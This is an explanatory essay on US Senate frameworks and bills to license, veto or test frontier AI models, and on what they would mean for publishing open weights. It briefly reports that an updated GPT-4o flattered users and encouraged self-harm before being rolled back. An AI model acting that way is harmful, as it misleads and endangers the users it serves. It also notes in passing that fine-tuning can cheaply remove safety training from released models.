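# Proposals in Congress to license or test frontier AI models, and what they would have meant for open weights

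## Open weights and government approval before release

Between September 2023 and September 2025, United States senators published two policy frameworks and introduced two main bills on the most powerful AI models. The proposals would have required developers of such models to register with the federal government, get its permission or submit to its tests before release. None of the four has become law. All four reflect a concern that a capable enough model might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or carry out a cyberattack. The proposals matter most for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because the government can do very little if it objects after publication.

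### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Most of the leading American companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests through a chatbot or an API (an interface for other software). Other developers post the file online, and a model released this way is usually called an open-weight model.

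The Senate texts usually say "open source", a looser term than "open weights". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open source in software traditionally means public code and methods that others can reproduce, while many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. The difference hardly matters for control, because a person who downloads the weights can run and alter the model without seeing its training data.

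Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't reliably take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a file down, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Weights can spread beyond the developer's control even after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta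 offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several public websites.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model once its weights are released. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters off, and the developer has no way to find out.

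Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, partly through fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. A user who has the weights can use fine-tuning to reverse this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of one Llama model for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals too, so a user can do this by accident. Companies that sell fine-tuning for their hosted models face a version of this problem, but they can withdraw the service.

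Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let groups with little money adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. For models too weak to be dangerous, the case for openness is strong. The dispute is over the few models near the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model will appear in an open one fairly soon.

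The timing of government review matters far more for open weights than for hosted models. If a regulator finds a problem in a hosted model a month after launch, it can still order the company to fix the model or shut it off. If the weights have been published, the regulator can only limit the damage, so it has to act before release to prevent it.

### The 10^26 threshold and Executive Order 14110

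A law about frontier models has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers care about capability, but nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until after training, and sometimes not until well after release. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to work with because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

Most of the proposals set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about 116 days. Before any government adopted the number, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* that 10^26 operations might be more than had been used to train any existing model. They wanted a rough way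 to identify the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had yet seen.

President Biden gave the figure legal force on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capability. The definition covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks include substantially helping a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards, which is the right approach if users can remove them. Because a capability definition is hard to apply in practice, the order also set an interim test based on training compute, for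 use until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Using the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial readiness for national defense, the order directed Commerce to demand three kinds of information from developers:

- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from attack;
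- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior, along with whatever the company had done in response.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

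These provisions did not require government approval, so a company that had filed its reports could publish its weights immediately, even if the red-teaming had gone badly. On open weights, the order called only for a public consultation and a report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, delivered that report in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarizes the report as concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act later.

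The reporting system never got far. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) announced a draft rule to make the reports regular, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the reports would have been quarterly and covered plans for the following six months. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110, the legal basis for the reporting system, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110.

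The threshold outlived the order because senators had adopted it. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Better data and algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, and Anderljung and colleagues already wanted regulators to look at more than the operation count. The main alternative is to test for the capability itself. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in 2026, moves toward this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether the model is covered. Such testing comes much closer to the actual concern, but a developer may not know whether the rules apply until the model has been built and tested.

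### License, veto and participation condition

The Senate texts contain at least three kinds of control over AI releases, though news reports tend to call any such rule "licensing". The differences would matter immediately to a developer about to publish weights.

Under a licensing requirement, releasing a model is unlawful until an authority approves it. In the United States, a company likewise may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved it. If the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licenses for both developing and releasing frontier models. They would reserve licensing for activities where large-scale harm is a real possibility and weaker tools look inadequate.

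Under a veto system, release is lawful unless an authority forbids it. Large company mergers work this way. The companies notify the antitrust authorities, wait for a fixed period, and may go ahead if the government does not step in. The bill that became S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), is built around a veto. A Commerce Department official "may prohibit deployment" after a review. If the official does not, the developer can release the model once it has met the bill's other duties. The official would have had more power than an antitrust agency, which generally has to persuade a court to block a merger.

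Under a participation condition, a developer may lawfully release a model once it has cooperated with a testing program, whatever the tests find. Similarly, a homeowner in England must commission an energy certificate before putting a house on the market. A terrible grade may lower the price, but the sale can go ahead. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would impose this kind of condition by setting up an evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy and requiring developers to take part.

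Government testers might find that a model gives real help with making a nerve agent when its developer is ready to post the weights. A licensing authority can block the release by withholding approval. An official with a veto can also block it, but must decide to do so before the weights are posted. If the law requires only that the company take part in testing, the company has already complied and may publish the weights.

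These categories describe what a text would do on the day it took effect, but a law's reach can expand later. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on S. 2938, finds no power of regulatory oversight in the bill, but argues that a duty to hand over information, with penalties for refusing, amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more active regulation. That outcome is not certain, but an agency that had spent years testing models would be an obvious choice if Congress later wanted to create a veto over releases.

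### Four questions for every proposal

What a proposal would have meant for open weights depends partly on which models it covers. A compute threshold exempts dangerous models that fall below it and covers harmless ones above it. Basing coverage on capabilities avoids both mistakes but requires a reliable way to test those capabilities.

A law that regulates only selling a model or offering it as a service might not cover someone who gives the model away. Both Senate bills close this gap by defining "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody. The definition expressly includes open-source release, so posting a model as a free download would count as deployment.

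The third question is who decides, and by what standard. Agencies differ in expertise and priorities. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, while Commerce deals with industry and exports. The standard probably matters more than the agency. An official could ask whether a model can help with a weapon at all, or whether it adds anything to what people can already do with existing models, textbooks and search engines. Specialists call the added risk marginal risk. This is a sensible measure, since blocking a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that if each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every release can pass while the total risk rises substantially.

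Finally, an order to shut down a hosted model can end a violation, but a fine for releasing weights punishes the developer without removing the copies already downloaded. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the release. It also has to be enforceable against the developer, and a company with no people or assets in the United States has much less to fear from an American fine.

### How a bill moves through the Senate

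A framework is a proposal for what a law should do. It has no legal effect, and no committee can vote on it. A bill begins when a senator introduces it. The Senate then refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it goes any further. If it does, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Senate can pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, or more slowly by a floor vote, which usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate first. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. If a bill hasn't become law by the end of the two-year Congress, it dies, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

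S. 5616 had almost no chance in its first Congress, because Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before that Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics's page *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists its introduction as the only action. Getting out of committee doesn't guarantee passage either. The Senate Commerce Committee reported a different AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), one day before Romney introduced his, and it also died when that Congress ended. S. 2938 has had more time, and its Congress runs until 3 January 2027.

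The table lists the four main texts. The FRONTIER Act and several Senate proposals followed in 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Form | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Blumenthal, Hawley | Framework | A new independent oversight body |
| April 2024 | Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Framework | Left open: Commerce, Energy, an interagency body or a new agency |
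| 19 December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Bill | A new office in the Commerce Department |
| 29 September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Bill | Energy Department |

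## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced the first of the four proposals, a one-page framework, in September 2023. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They had held two hearings on AI earlier that year, where several witnesses asked for tighter control over individual releases than the senators later proposed.

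### Altman's call for licenses

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. When Senator John Kennedy pressed each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses (Hendrix, 2023). He also wanted safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and audits by outside experts.

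Asked where to draw the line for licensing, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he preferred a test of capabilities. His examples were a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and one that could help create novel biological agents. He wanted regulation to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, without slowing down startups or open-source projects. But his exemption covered only weaker models, whether open or closed, so an open model above the line would have needed a license.

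Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted something closer to drug approval, in which a developer would have to convince outside scientists that a model's benefits exceeded its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that the country needed a new agency. She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Under her approach, publishing weights would trigger no duty by itself, and the rules would bind whoever later used the model in a risky way. That may work for a bank that uses AI to grant loans, but it would do much less to stop someone building a weapon, because that person would not comply with the rules.

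### The letter to Meta

On 6 June, three weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the spread of LLaMA beyond the researchers Meta had approved. The letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023) is the fullest statement of their views on open weights before they wrote the framework.

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted much of the case for openness. They wrote that full access to a model allows research that is harder on closed systems, and that open models could keep a few incumbents from dominating the field. But they also thought that, at least for now, companies could update and control centralized models more effectively. They complained that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused to write one. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, and that it seemed to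 have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment".

The harms Blumenthal and Hawley listed were mostly fraud, spam, harassment, malware and sexual images, and they didn't mention biological or chemical weapons. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, why Meta had not offered access through an API or a controlled environment instead, and whether it had a policy on which models to keep from the public, based on their capabilities or size.

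The letter ordered nothing, but it came from two senators who were working on legislation. Experts whom VentureBeat interviewed for *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw it as a threat to open-source AI, including Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute. In the excerpt that the institute republished under the same title, he argued that officials and makers of proprietary software both find it easy to "throw open source under the bus", officials because it is hard to control and companies because it competes with them.

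VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta as still committed to open release, and in July the company published Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial use.

### What witnesses said about open release

The next hearing, on 25 July, gave more attention to weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company had spent six months studying biological misuse with biosecurity experts. According to a second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he told the senators that existing AI tools could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a bioweapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected that within two to three years models might supply all the missing pieces. He was extrapolating from one company's tests, and Anthropic stood to gain from limits on open models because it sold access to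 closed ones. Amodei thought that the open models published so far carried limited risks and that small and medium-sized ones could stay open, but he worried about the open release of larger models in the future.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a longtime advocate of open source, went further. When Blumenthal asked how to stop people from adapting models for disinformation, Bengio suggested that developers stop releasing large pretrained models. He said governments could bring this about because very few companies could train such models. Later in the hearing he suggested more narrowly that the government should define what makes a system dangerous, keep updating the definition, and make sure that someone evaluates future models against it before release.

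Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that companies recall systems that break certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Companies can't recall published weights, so Russell's argument for holding their publishers liable fits open models better. He compared these publishers to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets, and argued that a warning on the packet would not free the seller from liability if a customer made a bomb.

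Blumenthal called open source a complicated issue and said it had advantages, but he did not commit to a rule. Nobody from Meta, whose release had prompted the senators' letter, testified at this hearing or at the hearings in May and September.

### The one-page text

The framework has five headings, and licensing comes first. In the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". So would companies whose models serve in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

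- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, which usually means control over the quality and use of training data;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies that sought licenses and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators also suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the body.

The senators wrote that companies must "register" and then described "licensing requirements", without quite explaining how the two fit together. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Oversight of AI* (2023), took the text to mean that companies must both register and pursue a license. This is the natural reading, since the senators promised a licensing regime in the heading. Blumenthal also spoke of a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development when he presented the framework at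 a hearing on 12 September (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023).

So the framework would license companies rather than individual models. Similarly, a bank needs a charter to operate but doesn't need the regulator to approve each loan. Altman and Amodei had both gone further and asked that each powerful new model pass tests before release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the framework in September but spoke of requiring licenses for "advanced AI models", which sounds more like licensing each model.

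The framework has no compute threshold. The senators named GPT-4 only as an example and didn't say whether a model would need to match its abilities, size or cost. If GPT-4 fell below 10^26 operations, as Anderljung and colleagues' estimate suggests, the framework would have covered models that the later proposals leave out. Open models have since passed GPT-4, so a fixed GPT-4 standard would now cover many releases that nobody considers close to the frontier.

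The framework doesn't mention open source or open weights, although Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the subject three months earlier. It doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons either, despite Amodei's testimony. National security appears only under export controls. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that a licensing system would first need definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. A framework can leave those definitions for later, and Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had circulated this one to invite comment.

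### What a licensed developer could publish

The framework can be read two ways on whether a licensed company could publish the weights of a new model after its own tests found that the model gives real help with growing a dangerous virus.

On the permissive reading, the company may release the model, because it has a testing program, it ran the tests, and the framework does not require the model to pass them. The framework also does not require the company to announce a release in advance or wait for approval. For a license holder, it would then work much like a participation condition.

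The restrictive reading rests on the words "risk management". A regulator could reasonably say that a company that publishes a model after such a test result isn't managing risk, and could refuse or withdraw its license. It could even require every licensed developer to keep the ability to monitor its models and switch them off, which would rule out open weights entirely. The incident-reporting condition also supports this reading, since a developer that publishes its weights would see few of the incidents.

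The permissive reading is closer to the text. But an oversight body would have to turn four short phrases into detailed rules, and it could adopt either reading without contradicting them. In practice, the framework left the decision on open weights to an agency that had not been created. Unless its rules required notice before each release, even a strict agency could withdraw a company's license only after the weights were public. That threat would mainly deter companies planning to train more models.

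The framework's licensing requirement covers companies "developing" the models, so a company could not have avoided it by giving a model away for free. The word "companies" leaves some doubt about whether the requirement would have applied to universities, volunteer groups and individuals. It's also unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes someone else's open model is developing a sophisticated model or using one.

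The second heading, on legal accountability, might have mattered more to publishers of weights than the license. It would let people sue AI companies when "their models and systems" violate privacy or civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. The effect on open weights would depend on whether courts still treated a model as the company's after a stranger had downloaded it, removed its safeguards and used it for fraud. If they did, publishers could be sued over conduct they could neither see nor stop, and many companies would probably stop publishing their best models, even if their license allowed it. Otherwise, the liability rules would hardly affect open weights.

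### Capture and the cost to small developers

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Licensing is particularly vulnerable to capture because the agency decides who may compete. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they can lend the agency experts it lacks. If the rules grow until only large companies can meet them, licensing protects those companies from rivals. Open developers have more reason to worry because a free model of similar quality takes customers directly from companies that charge for access.

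Several people, including supporters of regulation, warned in May 2023 that regulation could favor large companies. Marcus, who wanted a new agency, warned of rules so burdensome that "we just keep out the little players". Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. The framework Hawley signed four months later includes both a licensing agency and a right to sue.

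In July, Blumenthal conceded that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them, and argued that private lawsuits would be a good check. The framework adds strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. These would help with cruder kinds of capture, such as an official approving a license and then taking a job with the applicant. They would not reduce the cost of compliance, which can keep out a small company even when every official is honest.

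That cost could be substantial. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. In July, Blumenthal said that Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts, while another company, as he recalled, had used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether the law should require qualified testers, and Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high. Such a requirement is sensible for a model that might help with a pathogen, but it would be a heavy burden for a ten-person startup whose model only summarizes documents.

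Supporters can reply that the startup would never need a license. Altman wanted weaker models left alone, and the word "sophisticated" in the framework suggests something similar. But that depends on the threshold for needing a license and whether it rises as ordinary models improve, and the framework specifies neither. The reply also doesn't help Meta or any other developer that wants to publish a model near the frontier. For them, the dispute is more about the model's danger than the developer's size. A small publisher should not be exempt if openly releasing such a model is too risky, and even a rich company can fairly object to the license if it isn't.

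Other critics thought licensing would do too little. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in the institute's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges AI Regulation in Senate Hearing* that Altman's proposals left out limits on police and biometric uses of AI. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the September hearing that companies turn audits and assessments into box-checking exercises. His criticism applies to the permissive reading, under which a company could meet every condition and still publish a dangerous model.

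Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. No licensing bill from the two senators followed, and they returned to frontier models in 2025 with a testing bill. Their best-known industry supporters, Altman and Smith, had already appeared before a different Senate committee in May 2025 and urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) found that Congress had also shifted dramatically toward little or no regulation.

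### Export controls and published weights

Under the framework's third heading, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Most discussion of AI exports concerns chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can inspect. The hard case for models is a developer who posts weights online, where anyone in China can download them, without sending anything to China directly.

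The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of commercial technology with military uses, defines "export" to include sending an item out of the country in any manner. When someone in Shanghai downloads a file from a server in Virginia, the file leaves the United States, and a developer who posts weights without restrictions knows that this will happen. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the September hearing that AI software can travel anywhere "at the press of a button", and he therefore doubted that any one country could control it.

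There is a precedent for treating publication as export. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, exporting controlled encryption software includes making it available for download abroad, unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions. The department has since stopped controlling most publicly available encryption code, but the definition shows that the government can apply export controls to a public website.

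By contrast, the regulations exclude nearly all other unclassified software and technology once it is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the developer doesn't need permission first. A company that would need a license to send a controlled file privately to a Chinese laboratory can therefore generally avoid the requirement by posting the file publicly.

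This exclusion oddly puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. Meta first offered LLaMA only to researchers it approved, and a release like that probably doesn't count as published. If export rules had covered the weights, the limited release might have needed a license, while a completely open one would not have.

The Biden administration kept the exclusion for open weights when it first tried to control weights directly. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for some companies based in the United States and allied countries. The Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since restricting its export would achieve little when a better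 model was freely available. In May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It kept the underlying power to control exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

Congress could remove the exclusion for powerful weights. The Commerce Department could probably do so too, as it did for computer files that let a machine make the frame or receiver of a gun. A developer could then argue that the restriction violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. The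 court also said that the government may regulate protected code if its interest is strong enough, so even if weights were protected, the government might still be able to restrict a model that helps with weapons.

### Hawley's decoupling bill

Hawley turned the export idea into his own bill. At the July 2023 hearing he had called for "strategic decoupling" from China at every point in the AI supply chain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, and American technology stocks fell sharply. On 29 January Hawley introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he presented the bill as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity.

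Starting 180 days after enactment, the bill would prohibit the export of AI "technology or intellectual property" to China, along with transfers within China and re-exports from other countries. The ban covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and the definition of technology includes software and components made for AI, so model weights almost certainly qualify. The bill has no compute threshold and no test for dangerous capabilities, so it would treat a small translation model the same as one that could help with a nerve agent.

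Posting weights openly could count as exporting them to China. The text has no exception for published or open-source material, and the existing exclusion for published software comes from a regulation, which can't override a later statute. A developer who posts weights openly also knows that people in China will download them. On this reading, American companies would have to block Chinese users or stop publishing weights. Blocking might protect a company from liability, but it wouldn't keep the weights out of China for long, because anyone elsewhere could repost them.

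The argument against reading the bill as a ban on publishing AI software depends on the bill's borrowed definitions. "Export" has the same meaning as in the 2018 Act, which refers to items "subject to controls" under that Act, and published software generally isn't. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to write regulations, so the department could keep the exclusion for published software. In addition, a court might hesitate to find a ban on publication in a text that never mentions it.

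The broad reading seems somewhat better, because the bill creates its own prohibition for its own list of goods. If it applied only to items that other rules already control, it would add little. But the wording leaves real doubt, and a developer might stop publishing to avoid becoming the test case.

The research provisions are worded more narrowly. They would make it unlawful for Americans to "intentionally" transfer information about AI research "directly" to China or to a Chinese company or university. Someone who posts a paper or a model on a public site could argue that this isn't a direct transfer. A separate clause would ban AI research "in collaboration with" those institutions, which could cause problems for open-source projects regardless of how the bill treats the weights. If a volunteer at a Chinese university improves an American project's code and the Americans knowingly accept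 the change, they may have collaborated.

The penalties differ too. The bill applies the 2018 Act's penalties to violations of the export ban. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can apply even if the violation wasn't willful. The research offenses carry fines of up to $100 million for an organization and $1 million for an individual. Violators would also lose federal contracts and grants and be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could sue them for three times its losses.

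Even on its broadest reading, S. 321 would restrict AI models by destination, regardless of their capabilities. An American company could sell a model with serious bioweapon capability at home or in most other countries if it kept the model out of China, but it might face prosecution for publishing a harmless one. The bill would also prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, which on its face includes downloading DeepSeek's weights. It went to the Judiciary Committee with no cosponsors, and the American Institute of Physics's page *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* lists no action after the bill's introduction.

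## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a licensing system under which the government would decide, model by model, whether a developer could publish the weights. They suggested allowing open release only for models with a low risk of helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Only this framework has a separate rule for open release. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework doesn't mention open weights, and the two later bills treat an open release like any other deployment.

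The proposal was a letter, with a short outline attached, to Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who led the Senate's working group on AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licenses seven months earlier, but their proposal also covered privacy, children's safety and other matters.

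Congress never voted on the framework and it never became law, although AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, marks it as enacted. AGORA's entry, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), gives the date of enactment as 16 April 2024, the day the senators sent their letter. MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action Targets Risks, Private Sector Help*, a news report from the following week, called the framework "not yet a piece of formal legislation". AGORA lists the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a document of the same kind, as only proposed.

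### The September 2023 hearing

The framework closely follows testimony that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee heard on 19 September 2023. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Romney was its senior Republican. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney was more terrified by AI than hopeful about it. He raised the idea of having experts test each new generation of AI before a developer released it or put it "on open source". He doubted that senators could work out the safeguards themselves and wanted to put someone in charge who could hire the necessary experts.

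Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND, proposed overseeing AI hardware, training and release, the same three stages that the senators later used. He compared the review he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of rocket launches, which requires the rocket to point away from people's houses. His version was stricter than the senators', with independent assessments before training, during training and just before release, and the government could have halted development as well as release. Under the framework, developers would notify the government before training, but their models would be evaluated only before release.

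The witnesses disagreed about how much AI adds to the danger. Alstott thought information had been the last barrier to biological weapons, because an attacker doesn't need a rare material like the fuel for a nuclear bomb. Dewey Murdick of CSET said that barrier was already extremely low and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, were probably more urgent. If Murdick was right, keeping a model's weights private would do much less to prevent an attack.

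Alstott told the senators that RAND was comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI. RAND published the results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The senators' letter, sent three months later, cites RAND's preliminary 2023 report but not these results. The omission does little to weaken their case, since RAND had tested 2023 models and the senators wanted to regulate larger ones that did not exist yet. But the case for limiting open release therefore rested largely on a forecast.

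### Which models would have needed a license

The text from the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) would require a license only for models that meet two conditions. The developer must have trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure from Executive Order 14110. The model must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A weather-forecasting model would therefore need no license, however much computing its training took. A general chatbot above the threshold would need one even if its developer did not intend it for any of those four fields.

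The senators meant the framework only for future models. Their announcement describes models "still yet to be developed", although Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) gave ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models. The threshold was also well above the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta reported using to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta would therefore not have needed a license to publish that model's weights, as it did in July 2024.

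Small specialized models are a more serious gap. The senators left out Executive Order 14110's lower compute threshold for biological models. Someone could train a biology model with 10^24 operations, find that it was better than any chatbot at designing a virus, and post the weights without telling the government. The framework's reference to bioengineering doesn't close this gap, because it covers only models that also exceed the compute threshold.

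The senators would have reviewed the 10^26 figure regularly. In comments on the framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, said the figure would probably have to fall (MIRI 2024). It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in April 2024 using only about 6 × 10^24. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26, the developer could have published such a model without a license.

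The framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats but doesn't mention radiological ones. This looks like an oversight, because the senators' letter cites a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

### Duties before release

Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would have to notify the body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being stolen or leaked early.

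Developers would have to guard even weights they planned to release, because a leak during the evaluation would make them public before the government could decide whether the model was safe to publish. The hardware reports would serve a similar purpose. Without them, a developer that hadn't disclosed its training run could post the weights before the oversight body knew that the model existed. The senators didn't say what the penalty would be for doing so.

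### The tiered license

A developer would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license" before releasing a frontier model. The license would set how widely the developer could share the model. For example, the senators suggested that low-risk models "could be licensed for open-source deployment", while riskier ones could be licensed for vetted customers or limited public use.

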